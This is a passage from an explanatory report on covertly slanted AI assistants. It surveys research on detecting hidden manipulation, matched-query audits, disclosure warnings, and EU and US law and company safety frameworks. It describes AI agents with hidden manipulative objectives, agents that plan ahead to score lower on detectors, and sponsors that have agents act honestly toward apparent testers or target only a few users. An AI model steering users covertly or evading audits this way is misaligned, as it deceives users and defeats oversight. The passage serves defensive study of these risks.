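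A scale for embedded agents would have to start from different quantities: how many people use the assistant, for how long, and how much its answers on the chosen subject differ from those of an honest version. The simulation by Olejnik and colleagues applies the same idea by including a run without an operator for comparison. The company that runs the assistant could calculate all three quantities from its own records. An outsider could estimate the number of users from download figures and the difference in answers by testing, but would have to guess how often real users ask about sanctions.

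## Detecting covert steering and protecting users

Software that looks for manipulative language would probably find nothing in the haulier's briefings, because the slant comes from what the app selects and puts first. Even when such software finds manipulation, its scores poorly predict whether anyone changed their mind.

### Why reading transcripts is not enough

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested existing detectors on real conversations. In its dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, over 5 to 10 turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to six conditions. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one, or none, and it either had a profile of the user or didn't. When it had a hidden incentive, it also had a set of manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to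 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers then scored every conversation using methods from earlier work for detecting things like deception, unfairness or particular manipulation tactics. Of nine scores, only the overall persuasiveness rating correlated with the size of the belief shift, and only weakly (0.137, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The detectors may still identify manipulative techniques accurately, since a conversation can be full of flattery without changing the user's mind. The comparison also included conversations without a hidden incentive, so a detector that correctly found nothing wrong with honest advice would have appeared to fail if the advice changed someone's mind. But counting manipulative techniques in an operation's transcripts is not a reliable way to measure its effect. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found in their nine studies that how often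 a model used such techniques did not consistently predict its success.

Asking models to predict the belief shift directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the user's initial rating, then guessed the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance, but the predictions were still poor. The best model was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Always guessing no change would have been wrong by about 16 points, the average size of the shift.

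The models did worst when the agent had a profile of the user and a benign incentive, which the researchers think made its influence subtler. This suggests that a gentle slant would be hard to assess, and an auditor would also rarely know what the user believed beforehand. PUPPET measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so it can't show whether any transcript-based method would predict a lasting effect.

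Manipulative assistants that plan ahead may also be harder to detect. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) reports a hackathon project in which honest and malicious AI assistants advised simulated users. A detector that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged almost no honest assistants but missed 73% of the malicious ones. Scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 and flagging those above a low threshold reduced the misses to 20%. However, assistants that planned their strategy in advance got lower manipulation scores, and the simulated users followed their advice more often. Simulated users may not behave like people, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how well detection would work in real applications.

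### Asking the same question as different people

The alternative is to compare answers through an audit by matched queries, in which a tester invents many users who are identical except in one respect, sends the same question from each and looks for differences. Social scientists have long used this method to study discrimination, for example by sending employers matching job applications under different names. A tester could set up one group of accounts that mention running an export business and another that mention teaching, then use every account to ask the haulier's app for background on the sanctions. The tester might then compare the share of answers in each group that begin with the economic damage.

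In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran an audit of this kind on six AI systems, using 7,500 conversations. Each invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tended to agree with the user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. xAI's Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals.

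Averaging a system's answers across users would hide much of this steering, because a system that gives liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives can have the same average position as one that refuses to take sides.

#### How many queries an audit needs

The size of the audit depends on the size of the slant. If an honest answer begins with the economic damage a share *p₁* of the time, and a slanted one does so a share *p₂* of the time, the standard formula for the number of queries in each group is:

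n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a slant that raises the share from 50% to 60%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Slant | Overall share of answers that begin with the damage | Queries per group |
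|---|---|---|
| Ten points, for every user | 50% against 60% | About 385 |
| Two points, for every user | 50% against 52% | About 9,800 |
| Ten points, for 1% of users | 50% against 50.1% | Nearly 4 million |

The number of queries needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting a slant one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many. Timoneda had 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a gap of about 26 points or more, though pooling several groups makes smaller gaps detectable.

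#### Why targeted steering is so hard to find

In the last row of the table, the app slants its answers as strongly as in the first row, but only for one user in a hundred, perhaps owners of small exporting firms in closely fought constituencies. If the tester's invented users resemble the general public, the app will answer 99% of them honestly, and the other 1% will raise the overall share by only a tenth of a point. Detecting such a small difference would take nearly eight million queries across the two groups, which the app's owner would almost certainly notice.

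Guessing the target is therefore a better response to targeted steering than sending more queries. A tester who guessed correctly, and made every invented user in one group fit the target, would again need only 385 per group.

The tester can list many plausible targets, say 100, and test each one against its own comparison group. At the 5% level, 100 tests of an app that isn't steering users would produce about five false alarms, so each test needs a stricter threshold. A standard correction raises the requirement to about 916 queries per group, or about 183,000 in total. This audit is large but feasible, provided that the real target is on her list.

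The invented users also have to pass as real. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each AI-run user an age, a city, an education and one of nine political types, which makes it easy to create a varied group. But a profile may not be enough without matching behaviour. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get clearly partisan recommendations, so the researchers had the accounts also search. An agent that chose its targets from months of mail would be even harder to test with invented users, because each invented exporter would need months of plausible mail.

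#### What a difference does and doesn't prove

Ordinary assistants also change their political answers to suit the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six leading models and varied only the asker's self-description. With no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect.

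Models learn in training that people prefer answers they agree with, and the resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. If the haulier's app gave exporters gloomier answers about sanctions than it gave teachers, the cause might be sycophancy rather than a sponsor. A tester could check by putting the same questions to the underlying model outside the app, or to rival assistants. A gap that appeared only in one app, on one subject, would be much more suspicious than one that appeared everywhere.

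An audit that compares matched users can also miss a slant. If the app slants its sanctions coverage for everyone, exporters and teachers will get equally slanted answers and the audit will find no difference between them. The tester then needs another basis for comparison, such as other assistants, an earlier version of the app or the app's own coverage of similar sanctions against another country. None of these shows perfectly what an unslanted answer would be.

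A sponsor could also tell its agent to behave honestly whenever a user looks like a tester. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind a standard survey question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. A request for a morning briefing from an account that has been asking about diesel prices since March would be much harder to identify as a test than a long list of multiple-choice questions.

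### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Audits help the public only after someone completes and publishes them. The disclosure interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (unrelated to the DISARM framework) is meant to help people during the conversation.

In the experiment, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might get an agent that aimed to push them towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used the disclosure interface, which interrupted them after the agent's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a tag under each manipulative reply identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and brought up a short explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive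 it might serve.

People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's objective. Those with the disclosure interface moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They rated the agent's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were also less willing to follow its advice, but this difference was smaller than the differences in their ratings of its ethics and intentions.

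About 40% of users' messages went along with the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. Users were about six times as likely to dispute what the agent said as to challenge its motives. The views of users who went along more often tended to shift more, but these users may have been easier to persuade from the start.

#### An interface that already knew the answer

The researchers had given the agent its hidden objective, and before each reply the agent wrote a plan that named any tactic and incentive it was about to use. The disclosure interface displayed what was in the plan, so it did not have to detect anything.

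The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with their labels was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. They abandoned the approach and called building a reliable classifier an open problem.

The 78% figure is therefore an estimate of how much people benefit from nearly perfect information about an agent's tactics. A real tool would miss some manipulation and wrongly flag some honest advice. The experiment had no honest agent, so it could not measure how people respond to false alarms. Some of the difference may also reflect what people were willing to report, since someone who has just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may not want to admit that it worked.

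The company that runs a model is best placed to build a real version, because it can read any plan the model writes before answering. *AI Watchdog* (2026) explores using a separate agent to detect manipulative patterns in AI conversations and defend users against them. An independent watchdog would be useful against a dishonest company, but if it saw only the conversation, it would have the same problem that made the classifier fail. In the haulier's case, it would also need a list of the stories her briefing had left out.

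### Warning people in advance

A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't require a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked to a chatbot about politics. The text said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

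Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The reductions were modest, at about 2 points out of 100 in a study on housing policy and just over 3 in a study covering 15 political topics. Some participants in the second study were also told which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI in either study.

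The benefit of such a warning depends on whether the chatbot deserves distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of these also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that appeared to favour that party.

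The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28%. Among participants who saw no message, 34% abandoned the belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. Transcripts show that the warned participants wrote and argued more. A milder notice, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, had no effect.

Here the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. A sponsor could exploit this by spreading the idea that honest assistants favour the other side. Users would then resist accurate answers and might look for a "neutral" app, such as the sponsor's own. A warning that helps people judge each answer would be better than one that makes them doubt every answer, but neither experiment compared the two.

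#### Why warnings failed in writing tasks

In the *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* experiments, plainly warning people that the assistant was biased made no difference. One possible reason is that people make autocomplete's argument their own when they accept its words into an essay they are already trying to write, whereas a chatbot that argues against them gives them claims to reject.

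*Reactive Writers* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that people writing with an opinionated assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. A writer who knows about the bias can reject a bad suggestion, but she may never think of the point she would have made without the assistant.

The content of the warning could matter too. Orchinik and Rand warned that people can prompt a model to persuade, which describes a motive. The notice that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment presented bias as a defect that developers were trying to fix. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the point more directly by comparing a label identifying the chatbot as AI with a card that stated its persuasive aim and reproduced its instructions in full. It reports that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

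But knowing the motive does not always help people resist steering. In the book-shopping experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels disclosed a commercial motive but did little to change what people chose. When Salvi and colleagues later explained the whole experiment, participants who had seen the labels gave up their sponsored books about as often as those who had not. The researchers think participants learned more from hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation than from the labels. People see sponsored products every day and may not consider them a threat.

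Warnings may also work less well when the influence is pleasant. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that gave flattering personal advice. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to the advice. The paper suggests that the influence may come from feeling understood, which a warning doesn't change.

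These explanations are plausible, but the experiments can't show which is right because they also differed in their topics, models and measures. The haulier's app is more like the writing assistant and the flattering adviser than a chatbot that argues with her. She would also be reading the same warning for months, whereas all of these experiments measured a single session. People tend to stop noticing security warnings they see repeatedly.

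### Checks on memory, permissions, prompts and updates

Some safeguards don't depend on the user noticing anything. They are based on how known attacks work, and most come from ordinary computer security. Their effect on hidden persuasion is largely unmeasured.

Microsoft found companies using summary buttons to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. An assistant could prevent most of this by treating facts about the user differently from instructions about whom to trust. It can remember a fact such as "She exports machine parts" as normal, but it should get the user's explicit approval before saving an instruction such as "Treat this group as a reliable source", especially if the instruction came from a link or a web page. The memory list should also show when and where the assistant picked up each entry. Users and testers can check whether memory is slanting the answers by asking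 the same question with memory on and off.

**Permissions.** A news briefing doesn't need access to a user's mail. If the haulier keeps the two apart, the app can still slant her news, but it can't read her letters to learn her views or add text to them. Letting an assistant draft messages but not send them is a sensible compromise, though the autocomplete experiments suggest that approving each draft offers limited protection against its influence. Limiting which internet addresses an assistant can contact would also make it harder for an outsider to send new instructions to a planted prompt.

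A company can require a review of every change to its system prompt, as xAI promised after the Grok incident, and keep a log of changes that nobody can edit. An auditor with access to the company's servers could check that a published prompt is the one in use. These checks wouldn't rule out a slant because, as Timoneda points out, political behaviour can come from training, a system prompt, a program that blocks certain questions or a filter that alters the answer, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

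An assistant may behave differently after it passes an audit. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A test that recorded only the average position would have missed this. Auditors therefore need to repeat the same matched queries after each new version. They also need to test at unannounced times, because operators may be able to change a product without releasing an update, as AiFrame's could.

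The choice of product to test also matters. Timoneda reached the three commercial systems through their APIs and ran the other three on local machines. This makes thousands of controlled conversations practical, but it may bypass the instructions, memory and search tools of the public apps, where a sponsor who owned only the app would put the slant.

### When the owner is the sponsor

Most of these safeguards depend on the company wanting to keep its assistant honest. They work against a hacker, a marketing firm or a rogue employee. In the haulier's case, the owner is doing the steering, so several of them fail completely.

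| Defence | Against an outsider or rogue employee | Against an owner who is the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Review and logging of system prompts | Strong, if somebody reads the logs | Fails, because the owner approves the slant |
| Memory controls in the app | Good against planted entries | Fail, because the slant need not be in memory |
| Tags and warnings in the app | Useful if detection works | Fail, because the owner can leave them out |
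| Permission limits set by a phone or browser | Limit what an attacker can read and do | Still limit this, but don't stop slanted briefings |
| Checks by the company that supplies the model | Can reveal planted instructions | Work only if the app rents its model and the supplier looks |
| Matched queries by outsiders | Can find a broad slant | Can still find one, unless the app recognises testers or targets few users |
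| General warnings from schools or the media | Some protection in debates | The same, but untested on slow slanting |

A dishonest owner could even use the failed defences to gain trust. The haulier's app could have a memory page, a published system prompt and a button for reporting bias, and she could not check whether any of them was genuine.

The remaining defences are outside the owner's control. The haulier can read about sanctions elsewhere before she writes to her member of parliament, or ask an assistant from an unrelated company what her briefing left out. This takes effort and works only on subjects she thinks to check. Employees can also report what they see, though a sponsor can limit how many of them know about the operation.

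Users could also pool the answers they receive. Their accounts have real histories, so the app can't dismiss them as testers, and some belong to people the sponsor has targeted. If 385 members of the haulier's trade association and 385 teachers each shared one answer to the same question about sanctions, researchers would have enough data to detect a ten-point difference. They would still have to work out how much of that difference an honest app would have produced, since hauliers and teachers have different interests and a good assistant would take those into account.

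## Laws and company rules on covert manipulation

If the haulier's trade association pools its members' briefings and finds a clear slant on sanctions, the consequences for the app's owner depend on which rule a regulator uses. Some rules require proof that the slant changed what people did and caused serious harm, while others require proof only that the owner hid something, which is much easier to establish.

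### The European ban on manipulative AI

If the haulier lives in the European Union, the obvious rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series on the Act's bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the ban on manipulation remains in force. The changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are new bans and later deadlines for other duties.

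The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and the final version is dated 29 July 2025. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

A regulator would have to establish all four elements below, which follow the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the guidelines.

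| Element | What it requires | The haulier's app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive influence | Probably present, because the app hides whose interest the selection serves |
| Material distortion of behaviour | An aim or effect of impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Doubtful for one user; arguable for all users together |
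| Significant harm | Financial, physical or psychological harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | Very hard to show |
| Causal link | A plausible connection from the technique to the changed behaviour to the harm | Hard, because users also hear about sanctions elsewhere |

The ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, even if the provider intended no harm. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, and the app does nothing like that. The ban does not cover an AI system that appeals to people's emotions if the system is transparent and accurate, but the haulier's briefings are accurate without being transparent.

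Slow influence does not easily meet the requirement of material distortion, which means a substantial rather than minor impact on someone's behaviour. In the illustrative model of accumulation, the average shift after a year is 1 to 3 points out of 100, which looks minor for any one person. The haulier also kept the paragraph about sanctions because it was true, and nobody can show that she would have left it out of a letter she wrote alone.

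The law's wording gives a regulator two ways around this. First, the law covers groups as well as individuals, so the regulator could compare how many of the app's users wrote to parliament about sanctions with how many users of an honest version did. Second, the regulator doesn't have to prove an effect if it can show an aim of distorting behaviour. A system prompt telling the agent to weaken support for sanctions would be strong evidence of that aim, though the owner could reply that the instruction was only to change the emphasis.

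Harm is the bigger obstacle. None of the three types of harm in the guidelines clearly covers a change in how a parliament votes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters for political targeting could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm. However, under the guidelines, regulators should consider cumulative effects, scale, duration and how easily the harm can be reversed, all of which count against an operation that runs for months. A case against an assistant that steered people into ruinous loans would still be far easier to win than one against the haulier's app.

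A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It might apply to a companion app that exploited elderly users, but it would not help the owner of a haulage firm.

### European rules that require less proof

Data protection law may work better against covert manipulation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use personal data fairly, which excludes uses that would surprise or mislead the person concerned. If an app read a haulier's letters to learn which arguments about sanctions appealed to her, a regulator would need to show what the app did with her data and what the app's owner had told her, but not that she changed her mind. This rule would do little about an app that gave every user the same slanted briefing.

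EU consumer law also has a lower threshold, because a regulator only has to show that a commercial practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision about a purchase, not that it did. The haulier might well have refused to subscribe if she had known that a foreign government controlled the app. The offence would then be how the owner sold the app, regardless of whether the app changed her opinion of sanctions.

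The AI Act's transparency rules do little to expose covert influence. Since 2 August 2026, AI companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on sale before that date had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to the content they generate. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists a further duty for AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The haulier already knows that software writes her briefing, but none of these labels would tell her who is trying to influence her through it.

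The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but Orrick reports that the duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the Commission's guidance on this category excludes general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content. A sponsor would describe its app as a news service, not as a tool for influencing votes. The sanctions vote is also a parliamentary vote, not an election.

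### The code for the most advanced models

On paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the threat more directly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their legal duties, which its drafters expected to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions influence over several turns of conversation and cases where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence".

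That describes the haulier's situation well, but the code applies to models, not to the applications that other companies build on them. If her app runs on a rented model, the model's developer must consider whether the model could enable large-scale manipulation, but the app's owner has no duties under the code. The code is also about risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and ranking one story above another does not take an advanced model.

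### Foreign ownership and the TikTok ruling

In 2024 the US Congress restricted who may control an app, which avoided the need to prove that the app's content was slanted. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act made it unlawful for American companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its US operation was free of Chinese control. The government argued that China could collect sensitive data about TikTok's 170 million American users and covertly control what they saw.

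In December 2024, the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted both arguments and found that the law passed strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test for restrictions on speech. Six weeks later, the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) but relied on data collection. It treated this reason as content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what anybody says on TikTok. Tech Policy Press' *What the Supreme Court Got Right in the TikTok Decision* says that the majority largely ignored the argument about content.

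The Supreme Court therefore has not decided whether fear of covert slanting alone could justify such a law. A government might not need that argument to restrict an AI assistant, because an app that reads someone's mail collects far more sensitive data than a video app does. A law based on data collection could keep out a slanted assistant without anyone defining or measuring the slant.

The existing Act would probably not reach the haulier's app even if she lived in the United States. It covers apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Apart from TikTok and its parent company's other apps, these must have more than a million monthly users and let people see content that other users post. An assistant that answers each user privately doesn't fit that description. Some American states have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, but those bans don't protect the general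 public.

### Registration and consumer protection in the United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 comes closest to punishing what the haulier's app does. Anyone who carries out political activities in the United States under the direction of a foreign government must, unless exempt, register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute for that government. If the haulier were American, prosecutors would have to prove that the foreign government directed the app's owner and that the owner wilfully failed to register, but not that a briefing was false or changed any reader's mind.

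The proof would come from contracts, bank transfers and messages, which investigators can obtain only once they suspect something. A sponsor abroad may also be out of reach, as the Internet Research Agency's staff were after the 2018 indictment. That indictment accused them, among other things, of obstructing the government's registration of foreign agents. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The Act does not cover domestic sponsors, such as a group of local exporters.

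American consumer-protection law can apply to domestic sponsors. The Federal Trade Commission may act against a company for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The Commission would have a fairly strong case against an app that advertised "independent" news while taking a ministry's instructions. If the owner had not claimed to be independent, the Commission would have to argue that users assumed it and that the owner's silence misled them.

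A much narrower California law, which took effect in 2019, forbids using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about whether they are talking to a machine. Like the EU's labels, it deals with whether the speaker is an AI but not with whom the AI serves.

### What AI companies have promised

Company rules matter because the developer of a model can act without a court case. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described tests that measure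 how often a model tries to manipulate people and how effective those attempts are. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues use the same approach.

Under the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts. The change must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model and be likely to cause harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory. The April version also introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. These cover models that might escape human control and weapons such as biological agents, but not manipulation. A lower threshold for manipulation would suit slow political influence better than the existing one.

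The framework also recommends only moderate security against theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But slow harm gives people time to respond only if they know it is happening. Google DeepMind considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by its own staff. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

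#### OpenAI's change of category

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions across society. It said it would handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

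Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* singles out the complete removal of persuasion as unacceptable. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, since a slanted briefing will not kill thousands of people. But the criteria exclude harm that builds up gradually and is hard to count, however many people it affects.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI defines three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring how people use a model will often work better than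 testing the model before release. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the company was still using it in August to assess the cyber capabilities of a forthcoming model.

Companies have good reason to monitor how their models are used, because a test before release cannot reveal who will rent the model or what they will put in the system prompt. OpenAI caught Dark Clark by looking at what its operators typed. If the haulier's app ran on an OpenAI model, the most direct rule would be OpenAI's ban on using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI could close the account after reading one instruction about sanctions, without proving harm, intent or foreign control. A sponsor that ran an openly available model itself would escape this rule.

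A more basic weakness of capability thresholds against embedded agents is that they measure how persuasive a model is. The haulier's app influences her because she relies on it every day and cannot see what it leaves out, so a model well below Google DeepMind's threshold could run the whole operation.

### Slant and free speech

Newspapers in a free country are entitled to slant their coverage, and they do so every day. In the Supreme Court's TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". Jeffrey Fisher, who represented a group of TikTok creators, argued that ideas alone cannot threaten national security. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised the Court for ignoring the government's wish to control what Americans see, and argued that foreign rivals could easily steal or buy the same user data elsewhere.

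The objection is strongest against a rule that requires balance. An official whose government may want sanctions renewed would have to decide how much of a briefing on them should deal with their cost. A company that feared a fine might remove all political news. Users also have an interest in hearing foreign views. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

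Supporters of disclosure rules reply that the rules target concealment and don't restrict the opinion itself. The neighbouring state could keep publishing its case against sanctions, word for word, as long as readers could see who was making it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld labelling rules under the Foreign Agents Registration Act for three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, reasoning that the law did not stop anybody from showing the films and gave audiences information that would help them judge the content. Susser and colleagues draw a similar line between persuasion and manipulation, based largely on whether the influence is hidden.

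A sponsor who wants to stay hidden will ignore a disclosure rule, so the rule is mainly useful because it creates an offence that investigators can prove from records of payments and instructions. Labels may also fail to protect the people who read them, as they largely did in the book-shopping experiment. Secrecy sometimes protects people who have good reason to fear retaliation, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets for a similar reason. A rule that applied only when a government or paying client secretly directs an assistant's answers would cover the haulier's app without exposing people who write anonymous leaflets.
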